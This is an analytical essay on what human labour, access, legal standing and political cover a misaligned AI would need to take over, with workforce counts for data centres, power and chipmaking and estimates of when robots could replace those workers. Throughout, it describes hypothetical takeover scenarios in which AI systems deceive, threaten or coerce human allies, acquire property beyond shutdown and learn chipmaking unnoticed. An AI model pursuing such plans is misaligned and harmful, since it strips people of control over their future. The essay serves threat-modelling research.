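# What a misaligned AI would need people for in a takeover, and when machines could replace them

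## Defining the roles and choosing what to count

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI takeover is a sudden or gradual change in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people can no longer reverse it. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether AI systems would seek such control. A more practical question is what they would need in order to get it. AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people power, repair and guard, under laws written for people and companies. A system that tried to take power today would depend heavily on people, and the degree of that dependence affects how soon a takeover could happen and who could stop it.

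Writers have used the word "takeover" loosely. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2022), Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described it as a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, "loss of control", for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

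Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it. Disempowered people could still live in material comfort. Takeover comes closest to disempowerment, and the difference from extinction matters a lot when counting workers, because an AI that rules over living people can keep them at their jobs instead of having to manage without human work.

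People would supply four things. Physical labour is work that requires a body in a particular place, such as collecting a package from a counter. Privileged access is permission to enter, change or command a system that most people cannot reach, such as an office administrator's ability to reset every colleague's password. Legal and financial standing is the capacity to own things, sign contracts and hold money in a form that courts and banks recognise. A person needs it to sign the lease on a shop, for example. Political cover is support or tolerance from people with public authority, which keeps others from intervening. A mayor gives a noisy new plant political cover by assuring worried residents that the town backs it.

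A human helper is anyone whose work, access, name or support serves the AI's plan. A knowing helper understands that they serve an AI acting against human control. An unwitting helper doesn't know this. Someone has hired or deceived them, or they are just doing an ordinary job. The operator of a power station that feeds a data centre would be an unwitting helper even if the AI never contacted them.

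The two kinds of helper differ in whether they know the purpose of their work, not in whether they know who hired them. *Hire humans for any task* is the home page of RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, accounts or machines) can hire people to inspect a storefront or document an event. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, an article for the newspaper El País, called the marketplace's success symbolic for now and showed one of the people hired through it, standing in central Budapest with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". That person knew the employer was software, but would still have been an unwitting helper if the errand had secretly been a step in a hostile plan.

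Knowing is also different from being willing. Someone who acts under threat may understand exactly what they are serving and hate it.

### Where the question comes from

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, gives an early and fairly concrete account of why AI systems would want human allies. It sets superintelligence aside and supposes a very large number of AI systems, each about as capable as a skilled person working remotely. Using figures adapted from Cotra's earlier forecasting work, it estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

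Karnofsky argues that the AIs would guard against people switching off their servers by looking for an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories out of reach of a shutdown. They would use deception, threats or promises of good treatment later to win over human allies, who would rent servers and acquire property for them. Since the headquarters would officially belong to people, authorities could find it hard to notice the danger or respond to it.

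All four services appear in this scenario, though Karnofsky does not sort them that way. Allies who hold the property provide legal standing. The heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs provide access if they are threatened into cooperating. A political leader under pressure, or a government that strikes a deal, provides cover. People also help manufacture robots, some without knowing whom the robots will serve. Karnofsky adds that the AIs could sometimes do without an ally, because renting server time does not usually require appearing in person. He calls the whole account speculative and does not estimate how many people it would take. In a variant where only a few AIs exist at the start, "a few human allies" are enough to begin.

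Karnofsky spends little time on the people who run power stations and chip factories, who would presumably be at work anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make that assumption explicit in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that an AI could rely on human infrastructure until it developed something better, using existing machines to build the next ones until it needed nobody. They don't estimate how long this would take or how many people would be working to support the AI during that time. But their account distinguishes two groups that are easy to confuse, the few people an AI would have to win over and the many whose ordinary work it would use.

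RAND, an American policy research organisation, came at the matter from the far end. Its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examined whether AI could kill every human being by way of nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate. As The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarises them, the requirements common to all three were:

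- an objective to cause extinction;
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery under computer control;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into taking actions, and to avoid detection.

Michael Vermeer, who led the work, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. His team started from the hypothesis that AI is not a conclusive extinction threat in any scenario, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

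On RAND's analysis, two of these requirements are in tension, because the AI needs people's help early on but has to be able to keep operating once there are no people. Vermeer explains that even after society began to collapse, extinction would take further action, and by then the maintainers would be gone. According to The Sociable, the RAND researchers thought that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, and that an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to act in the physical world at all.

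That holds for extinction but not for takeover, where Cotra's more recent work is the most useful. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone to replace the argument over whether "artificial general intelligence" has arrived. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers deployment as well as ability. If AI systems could in principle run power stations but people still ran them, the sudden loss of those people might leave the AIs unable to build and place robots in time to save the grid. In that case the population would not be self-sufficient, however capable the AIs were.

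Cotra argues that an AI would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, since it would otherwise bring itself down too, but not necessarily before taking over. She finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while people still did key physical tasks for them, and she notes that they might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. She also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do scattered tasks throughout the production chain and nobody is sure how hard they would be to replace. Most of the difficulty in measuring AI's dependence on people lies in that period.

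### What dependence buys

AI systems' dependence on people gives people some leverage, and two papers from November 2026 address how much. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems that suffers repeated shocks and that people can restore. If the AIs rely entirely on people for restoration, the shocks keep reducing their numbers relative to the human population, the pressure they put on human growth weakens, and the human population never falls to zero. These AIs cannot eliminate the people who repair them without endangering themselves. This protection holds only under full dependence. Once AI systems can restore themselves and grow fast enough alone, their numbers in the model increase without bound.

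*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the relationship between people and an AI as a bargain over resources. In the following, θ is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep if people no longer contributed. The AI depends on people completely when θ = 0 and not at all when θ = 1. If people receive a share x of all resources, enough to sustain the labour and institutions the AI uses, the AI produces with the remaining 1 − x at full productivity. If it acted alone, it would have all the resources but would produce at only a fraction θ of its full productivity. An AI that cares nothing for people therefore gains from the arrangement only if 1 − x is greater than θ.

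People gain only if x exceeds the share that would leave them as well off as they were before AI. In Mohseni's formula, that share is 1/s, where s is the factor by which AI raises the productivity of resources that people hold. If AI doubles that productivity, people need half of all resources to be no worse off than before, so no split can benefit both sides once θ reaches one half.

On these assumptions, people lose the protection well before the AI stops depending on them. In the doubling case, even an AI that would lose 40 percent of its output without people could no longer gain from paying them enough to leave them better off than they were before AI. Mohseni concludes that mutual need is no substitute for alignment. The model uses no data on the current value of θ, and Mohseni assumes rather than derives that independence grows with capability. Two developments would end the dependence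 in this account: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing without people. The dependence might not end if new tasks for people kept appearing.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone reports that AI needs ten million people. The figure could mean at least three things.

The count could be the number of people who do the relevant work now. This is the easiest of the three to find, because an analyst can build it from figures that employers and statistical offices publish. It reflects how firms organise the work at today's wages and with today's machines, but it does not show how few people could do the same work if someone had a strong reason to use fewer.

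The count could cover the remaining workforce, meaning the people a function still needs after machines have taken over the rest of the work. This number is hypothetical until the automation has happened, and it depends on which machines the analyst assumes.

Or it could be the number of knowing helpers. A plan might need very few of these, while millions of other people unknowingly supply it with electricity and spare parts. Knowing helpers also might not belong to that workforce. One could be a minister who quietly drops an investigation.

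The remaining workforce and the number of knowing helpers are connected, though, through secrecy. While a plan stays hidden, the staff of a power station help it by doing their normal jobs, without being told anything. If the AI's bid for control becomes public, the same staff could walk out, and the AI would need them to stay, whether from fear, agreement or because they have no alternative. (They might well stay anyway, since their own families need the electricity.) The remaining workforce is thus roughly the largest number of workers whose cooperation an openly hostile AI would have to secure, and the number it would have to recruit beforehand may be far smaller.

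This is why Cotra cares about orders of magnitude. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, she told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that for modelling threats it really matters whether an AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious part of the threat. A million workers are the labour force of a large city. Nobody could recruit or threaten them one by one without the news getting out, and if a tenth of them refused to work, the effects would show quickly. A thousand people would fit on one industrial estate, where a single armed group or frightened government could hold them.

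A headcount can overstate or understate people's bargaining power if it ignores how easily the AI could replace each person. Cotra described to Lee a case in which a thousand people with no special skills sustain an AI population, wearing cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do. This is AI-directed human labour, physical work that people with little expertise can do by following an AI's moment-by-moment instructions. If it worked well, almost any healthy adult could replace almost any other, and one person's refusal would barely hinder the AI. A thousand engineers who alone understood their machines would have much more bargaining power.

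Lee accepted that such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but he disputed the figure of a thousand people. He argued that the tasks that still need a person are scattered across the world. If a resource has to come from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and a robot that does 99 percent of a job still needs a person there for the last 1 percent. Lee thought the total would be far more than thousands, though he would not choose between millions and hundreds of millions.

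Neither of them had an actual count. Cotra's figure for today, tens of millions, was a guess, and she said she would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how the number shrinks.

### A rule for counting

Any such map must first specify what the AI is supposed to be able to do. Keeping existing chips running for a year requires power, cooling and repairs. Keeping an AI population going for decades also requires replacement chips, the factories that make them, and the mines and chemical plants that supply those factories. Cotra's full definition also includes growth, which would eventually require new sources of energy and new science. Each step adds functions to the list, so two analysts who choose different steps can reach very different totals and both be right.

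Lee's mine in Chile suggests how to do the sum. Work shrinks with automation, but the need for someone to be present does not shrink along with it. For each site, then, the analyst works out two figures:

- the on-site minimum, which is the fewest people who can cover a place that still needs someone present;
- the workload left after automation, measured in today's workers, divided by how much more each remaining worker gets done than a worker does today.

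The need at that site is the larger of the two, and the total is the sum over all sites. Written out, with W for today's workers at a site, a for the automated share of the work, p for output per worker relative to today and m for the on-site minimum:

people needed = sum over sites of max( m, W × (1 − a) / p )

A site can seldom run with only one person. A post that someone must fill day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four people at forty hours each, and about five after allowing for holidays and illness. Where a fault can wait a day, one travelling crew might look after many locations, and the analyst should treat the whole area the crew can reach in time as one site.

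To see how the rule works, consider an invented industry with 10,000 sites that employ 2,000 workers each, or 20 million people in all.

| Invented case | Work left per site, in today's workers | People needed per site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000,000 |
| 95% automated, output per worker doubled | 100 | 50 | 500,000 |
| 99.9% automated, output doubled, no minimum | 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
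| 99.9% automated, output doubled, minimum of five | 2 | 5 | 50,000 |

If 95 percent of the work is automated, each site still has enough left for 100 of today's workers. If output per worker also doubles, 50 people can do it, and the total across 10,000 sites falls to 500,000. With 99.9 percent automated and the same doubling, each site would need one person, or 10,000 in total. But if each site needs at least five people, the total can't fall below 50,000.

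In this example, each site reaches its minimum staff at 99.5 percent automation, when ten workers' worth of tasks remains and five people can do it. Beyond that point, better machines of the same kind don't reduce the headcount. It falls only if some sites can run with nobody there or if there are fewer sites. To get from 50,000 people down to Cotra's thousand, 9,800 of the 10,000 sites would have to run entirely unattended while the other 200 kept five people each. Unattended sites are therefore a better sign that the dependence is about to end than a report of "99 percent automation", which measures only how much of the work has been automated.

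The rule suits physical labour best. Privileged access, legal standing and political cover involve little work. If a payment needs two signatures, the work takes a few minutes, but the minimum is two people until someone changes that requirement or the system behind it. For these services the count depends almost entirely on the minimum, so the relevant evidence is in procedures and statutes more than in robotics.

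### Common errors

The most common mistake is to count jobs when the question is about functions. A technician's job at a data centre might include replacing failed parts, signing for deliveries and showing visitors around. Machines could take over most of these tasks without eliminating the job. In Cotra and Lee, for example, Lee expects 95 to 99 percent of a person's job to be automated, with someone still employed to do the rest. A company can also abolish a post and give its one indispensable task to a colleague, so that employment falls but a person is still needed for that task. Other jobs, such as those in a chip factory's canteen, serve the workers rather than the machines and would not be needed once the workers were gone.

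As long as workers remain, though, someone has to provide their food, housing and medical care. Mohseni's model represents this as the share of resources that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. A count that includes mines and power stations but omits farms and clinics is too low for any AI that plans to rely on people for years.

Adding up the counts for the four services can also overstate the total, because one person may provide several. The owner of a small warehouse may hold the keys, sign the lease and unload the trucks, and would be counted three times. The number of people available doesn't measure how many an AI would need. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, which indicates only how many people have signed up for errands.

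A takeover could be a danger while AI still needs people, although some readers assume the danger begins only once AI is self-sufficient. RAND's requirement that an AI operate without maintainers comes from an analysis of extinction, and Cotra says explicitly that nobody should wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

The opposite error is to treat every helper as a willing traitor. This makes a takeover look nearly impossible, since tens of millions of people will not knowingly join a plot against their own species. But hardly any of them would have to, because most would be doing their usual jobs, such as running power plants. The people who had to understand what they were doing might be few enough to escape notice.

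## Counting the people who keep AI hardware running

Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people covers a long chain of industries. Technicians look after the servers that run a model. Other people run the power stations, make the chips, build the machines that make the chips, mine the raw materials and transport everything. How much of this chain an AI would need depends on what it was trying to keep running, and for how long.

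An AI might want to run a few copies for some months, keep all of today's AI hardware running for years, or expand that hardware. It could put off expansion for a while because, as Cotra points out in *Self-sufficient AI*, AI systems could at first multiply on the chips they already had by making smaller versions of themselves or writing more efficient code. She expects those savings to run out eventually.

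### Data centres

Data centres employ few people for their size. Meta (2026) expects 300 permanent jobs at the 1,000-megawatt campus it is building in Lebanon, Indiana, whose capacity will be roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Google expects to create 200 permanent jobs at a 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City, according to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*. Latitude Media's *Data center jobs aren't at servers, they're in energy* gives an industry benchmark of 25 to 40 operators per 100 megawatts at the most automated sites.

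The cloud company Oracle gives much higher numbers. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (2026), its senior vice president Josh Pitcock put the number of people at a typical site at more than a thousand. In a fact sheet, Oracle (2025) promises nearly 1,700 lasting jobs across its campus in Abilene, Texas, and a planned 600-megawatt expansion nearby. The campus alone has a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

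| Site or benchmark | Capacity | Permanent staff | Staff per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Lebanon | 1 GW | 300 | 300 |
| Google, Kansas City (Built In) | 0.5 GW | 200 | 400 |
| Industry benchmark (Latitude Media) | 0.1 GW | 25–40 | 250–400 |
| Oracle, Abilene with expansion | 1.8 GW | 1,700 | about 940 |

These figures are all promises or benchmarks rather than payroll counts, and companies that want a town's approval have a reason to promise many jobs. Oracle's figure also describes a plan that has changed, because Microsoft has taken over the expansion site (Epoch AI, *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*). For the same Abilene project, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a guaranteed minimum of 57 jobs, although the city's development corporation expected 100 from the first phase alone. The article also reported that Microsoft already employed 325 people across all its Texas data centres.

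Opponents of data centres have the opposite incentive. *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026), by the environmental advocacy group Food & Water Watch, estimates that as few as 23,000 people held permanent jobs at American data centres in 2024. Even if the true number is several times higher, data centre staff are a tiny share of the workers in the supply chain.

Besides server technicians, Pitcock lists engineers who repair the electrical and cooling systems, security guards, and logistics staff who receive shipments and order parts. Software has taken over much of the repetitive work, such as rebooting systems. In IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers*, Michael Gale of the data company EnterpriseDB expects people to handle mainly the unusual events. According to the article, 11 percent of advertised technician and engineer jobs were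 remote in 2025, up from 6 percent a year earlier. An AI could presumably do most of that remote work itself, but it would still need someone to swap a failed server or fix a leaking coolant pipe. Because guards protect the site from other people, an AI at odds with the population might need more of them.

### Electricity

A modern gas-fired power station needs even fewer people than the data centre it feeds. The utility Entergy plans to run a 754-megawatt plant in Arkansas with about 22 full-time staff, or 29 per gigawatt, according to its *Jefferson Power Station*. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, so 22 can cover only four such posts, and the plant is already close to its on-site minimum. Wind farms with storage need about three times as many permanent staff as gas plants of similar capacity, according to Latitude Media.

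Those 22 people don't produce the gas, maintain the pipeline or repair the power lines. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy jobs worldwide in 2024, including jobs in vehicles and energy efficiency. It counted 22.6 million in generating, moving and storing electricity, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

More than half of the energy workforce are what the IEA calls applied technical workers, such as electricians, pipefitters and power-line crews. Their work is mostly manual. The IEA finds that energy companies already use AI to speed up permits and improve training, but that current uses do little to reduce the need for these workers in construction, operation and maintenance.

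### Chips and the machines that make them

Most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. Many of them have little to do with AI. In 2025 the company made 12,682 products for 534 customers, according to its *Letter to Shareholders*. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 58 percent of its revenue that year, Manufacturing Dive reported. If the same share of its staff worked on that category, that would be about 52,000 people. The true number is probably lower, since advanced chips sell for more and may bring in more revenue per worker.

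Lee, in his debate with Cotra, supposes that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks. Someone with very specific knowledge still has to repair the machines when they fail, including at night.

Many of the most difficult machines come from ASML, a Dutch company whose equipment prints circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists a workforce equivalent to more than 44,000 full-time employees, 5,100 suppliers, and sales of 535 systems that year. The company is simplifying its management in a restructuring that will remove about 1,700 positions overall, including some leadership roles, but it is still adding people in manufacturing and customer support, who build and service the machines (Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026)).

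### Mines, transport and the missing total

There is no comparable figure for mining and transport. A copper mine or a shipping line serves many industries, so we can't tell from its payroll how many of its workers support AI. Some materials are also needed more urgently than others. Cotra's list of what a growing AI population would need begins with very pure quartz from specialised mines, which becomes the silicon in new chips. An AI running on existing chips could do without those mines for years, but a gas-fired power station needs fuel every day.

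TSMC, ASML and American data centres together employ about 157,000 people, using the low estimate for the data centres. This total leaves out the makers of memory chips and other equipment, and data centres in other countries, but even five times as many people would be fewer than a million. Cotra's estimate of tens of millions makes sense only if it includes industries that also serve the rest of the economy, above all electricity.

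Whether to count those industries depends on whether an AI could separate its supply from everyone else's. Some data centres are starting to do this for commercial reasons. Oracle's fact sheet describes two planned campuses with gas-fired plants on site, and the one in New Mexico is meant to run independently of the local grid. A campus like that needs gas but no long-distance power lines, so a small number of AI copies might depend on a few hundred people on site and an unknown number in the gas industry. The separation is never complete, though, because the workers need electricity at home.

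### How long existing chips would last

The 134,000 people at TSMC and ASML matter to an AI only once it needs new chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years. More recently, Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, modelled the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre using chip lifetimes between three and seven years.

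Epoch's figures are based partly on how quickly cloud companies write off equipment. A company may retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity. An AI that couldn't get new chips wouldn't have that reason to retire old ones, so it might keep using them for longer than the write-off periods.

Some chips would also survive longer than the average. In a simple model where chips fail at random and last L years on average, the share still working after t years is e^(−t/L).

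| Average life | Half still working after | One tenth still working after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 11.5 years |
| 7 years | 4.9 years | 16.1 years |

On these assumptions, an AI that could manage with a tenth of today's computing power could go without a chip factory for at least seven years and perhaps sixteen. Real chips may wear out at similar ages, which would make the stock fall more sharply towards the end, and pumps and power supplies also fail. Keeping some machines switched off as spares would make the stock last longer.

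Keeping the whole stock of chips running is much more demanding. At an average chip life of five years, an AI would have to replace about a fifth of its stock every year. It would need more than a fifth of the chip industry to do this, because each step from raw silicon to finished chip requires its own machines and specialists, even for a small order.

### What it takes to build one gigawatt

Expansion needs the most people, and here there are usable numbers. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from a Washington think tank, estimates the on-site labour for new AI infrastructure. It uses three coefficients, measured in person-years, where one person-year is one person working full time for a year. For a gigawatt of data centre and a gigawatt of generation to power it, they give:

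- data centre: 1,000 MW × 5 = 5,000 person-years;
- generation: 1,000 MW × 6 = 6,000 person-years;
- transmission: 1,000 MW × 0.05 = 50 person-years.

Building the data centre and power station takes about 11,000 person-years, or 5,500 people working for two years. Running them would take about 330 people, using Meta's figure for the data centre and Entergy's ratio for the power station. Building them therefore takes as much labour as running them for 33 years, or more than 11 years with Oracle's higher staffing ratio. These figures exclude the people who make the chips, turbines and transformers.

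CSIS assumed the totals of five, six and 0.05, then used public data to divide them among trades. The consultancy Chmura cites a study that puts the peak construction workforce at 0.7 to 2 people per megawatt, with 18 to 36 months of work per building. Even if the crew stayed at its peak throughout, construction would take between one and six person-years per megawatt, so CSIS's five is near the top of the range.

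Abilene suggests the estimate could also be too low. Oracle's fact sheet reports more than 6,400 construction workers on site every day for a 1.2-gigawatt campus, or over five per megawatt. One year at that staffing level would use all the labor CSIS allows for, and construction there began in 2024. The site may be unusual, since its builders were in a hurry and were also installing gas turbines. Still, 11,000 person-years looks like a reasonable middle figure, and a fast project could need considerably more.

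Other data centres also need far more people to build them than to run them. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* (2026), which reviewed several economic reports, found that data centres employ 1,000 to 10,000 people during construction but only 50 to 400 permanently.

Many of the builders need long training; electricians, for example, train for four to five years. In CSIS's model, each megawatt of AI data centre takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work, so a one-gigawatt site would need roughly 900 electricians for a year. CSIS's highest scenario, in which the United States adds 50 gigawatts of generation by 2030, would require about 140,000 more skilled workers than the country would otherwise have. An AI trying to grow quickly would face the same shortage as the companies building AI data centres now.

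### Thousands or tens of millions?

Lee accepted Cotra's guess that AI currently needs tens of millions of people, but they disagree about how low that number could go before it reaches zero.

Cotra's idea that a few thousand people might eventually be enough assumes a much larger workforce of robots. In Cotra and Lee, she explains that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies to do physical work. Nearly all of these would be robots, and people would do odd jobs such as picking things up and putting them down, as they do in today's most automated factories.

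Lee thinks no single town could house everyone who does this work, because some tasks tie people to particular places. His examples include working at a mine in Chile, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. He once suggested that a society run by AI through people with earpieces would need tens of millions of such people.

Lee also doubts that there would be a long period in which an AI needed only a thousand people. If so little human work remained, he argues, the AI could do it with poor robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. This suggests that an AI would depend on a very small human workforce only briefly before it needed no people at all. If Lee is right, Cotra's scenario is still possible, but there would be less time in which an AI could rely on a few coerced people to keep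 it running.

ASML's supplier count gives some idea of what keeping to Cotra's figure of thousands of people would require. If each of its 5,100 suppliers had one site, and each site needed five people to keep a single post filled around the clock, those sites would need 25,500 people. That covers only one equipment maker's direct suppliers. Some of them surely provide things an AI could do without, such as office services, but the important ones have suppliers of their own.

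Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, also suggested that while automating a chip factory might pay well, the makers of minor components further up the supply chain have less incentive to automate. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would handle these varied jobs, much as language models learned many kinds of office work at about the same time. Her forecast of a small human workforce therefore depends on robots that can move from one industry to another.

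Until machines can carry out any AI production without people, even the last few thousand workers could stop it by leaving. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that output in every major sector would fall to zero without people, however many machines the sector uses. She calls the first point at which machines alone could produce anything "adequacy". To reach it in AI production, machines would have to run everything from chip factories to power plants on their own.

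### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down, is another reason Lee expects AI to depend on people for a long time. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He suggests that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

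Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, so machines will already have much of the knowledge. She adds that sufficiently intelligent systems could learn the rest as people would, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

Lee was not sure that replacing the staff would be profitable. It would save their wages, but he doubted that a factory would run much faster without them. Collier and Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and attempts to make chips in the United States have run into a shortage of trained people. Lee suggested that the shortage might show how hard tacit knowledge is to transfer. He may be right, but a company would also pay more for a machine that could do experts' work when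 experts are harder to find.

AI Impacts uses the idea of tacit knowledge to respond to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI kills everyone on Earth within the same second. It argues that an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, and that once its chips wear out, it needs the entire supply chain that makes new ones. The AI can't be confident that it can run that chain until it has tried, so killing everyone first would risk its survival on untested skills.

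AI Impacts accepts that the AI could practise these skills beforehand, but argues that people would notice. It may be very hard to tell whether an AI is lying about its aims, but it is much easier to see that it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid. The AI could also persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but it would need all the relevant experts to cooperate, and they are spread across several countries. That would be harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

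A reader's comment below the post objects that the post never considers how the AI would try to solve the problem, and so misses obvious ways to make it easier. One is to keep using existing chips. An AI with enough robots to keep the power on would have several years to learn chip-making by trial and error before too few chips were left to run it. This would still be risky, but less so than the post suggests.

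Cotra's first reply to Lee also weakens the argument about detection. If chip companies automate their own factories to make money, AI systems will practice making chips openly, with the owners' approval. ASML says its support engineers already use AI to diagnose machines in the field. Nobody watching for an AI secretly teaching itself to make chips would find that suspicious.

AI Impacts' argument, like RAND's analysis, is about extinction, and it is a much weaker argument against takeover. An AI that held power over living engineers would have a reason to treat them well, or to guard them closely, because of their unwritten knowledge.

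### Ordinary workers with expert instructions

AI that directs human workers could make experts easier to replace before robots can replace human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, treats AI-directed human labour as the first stage of rapid industrial growth, before factories full of autonomous robots. An AI would advise each worker in real time and use recordings of their work to improve how the whole factory runs. Forethought expects this stage to come first because it requires better AI but not better robots.

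It estimates that AI direction could increase physical output about tenfold, in three parts:

- individual workers would become about twice as productive, since studies find that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average;
- better planning would make firms about three times as productive, which is roughly the gap between top firms and the average;
- the number of manual workers would about double, as people whose office jobs AI had taken over moved into physical work.

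These multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. The figures come from comparisons between existing workers and firms, and nobody has yet shown that an earpiece can turn an average worker into one of the best.

The tenfold figure overstates how far an AI could reduce the headcount, because its third part increases output by adding people. Only the first two parts raise output per worker, by a factor of six at most. A sixfold gain would still leave almost four million of the 22.6 million people in electricity. TSMC and ASML would probably gain less than the average firm, since they are presumably already among the best-run companies. The gas plant in Arkansas would hardly gain at all, because its staff of 22 is already near the minimum for covering its posts.

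Having an AI direct the work would have a larger effect on who could do it. More than half of data centre operators struggle to find qualified candidates, according to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026). An AI that could talk untrained people through repairs would not be limited to qualified candidates.

How far this would go depends on the task. Finding a failed valve mostly takes knowledge, which an AI can pass on in a sentence, but welding a chilled-water pipe also takes practice. In discussing robots, AI Impacts notes that most people find particular skills hard to learn even though their hands are physically capable of them. CSIS adds that tradespeople learn to recognise hazards largely by working beside experienced colleagues. An AI that relied on beginners for high-voltage work would probably lose some of them and some of its equipment while they learned.

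## Judging how far robots can replace those workers

An AI could do without the people who keep its hardware running only if it had enough machines that could do the same physical jobs and a way to maintain them. Humanoid robots attract the most attention because most workplaces and tools are built for people. Forethought expects many of the first general-purpose robots to be humanoid for that reason, though it thinks more efficient shapes will replace them later.

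### Robots shipped

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, put worldwide shipments of humanoid robots at more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

Other sources give different counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives a lower count from the firm Smart Analytics Global and a higher one from a Chinese trade alliance. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a third research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest figure, from a Chinese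 industry body called the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100. The committee says China alone shipped more than 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total.

| Who counted | What the count covers | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | over 22,000 |
| IDC | World | nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese trade alliance | Chinese makers | over 30,000 |
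| Committee of 100 | China | over 40,000 |

Companies can count a robot when they build it, ship it or book the sale, but this choice seems to explain little of the gap. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the Chinese maker Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. The highest of these numbers is 10 percent above the lowest, whereas the committee's count is more than 80 percent above Counterpoint's.

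Differences in scope could matter more. An article on the website of the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) notes that a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley leaves out prototypes, trial units and robots that companies build for their own use, so a count that included them would be higher. Scope may also explain why figures for China's share differ. Koetsier's headline gives China 95 percent of the market, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives a much lower share from the same research firm. Both could be right if one covers robots from Chinese companies and the other covers deliveries inside China.

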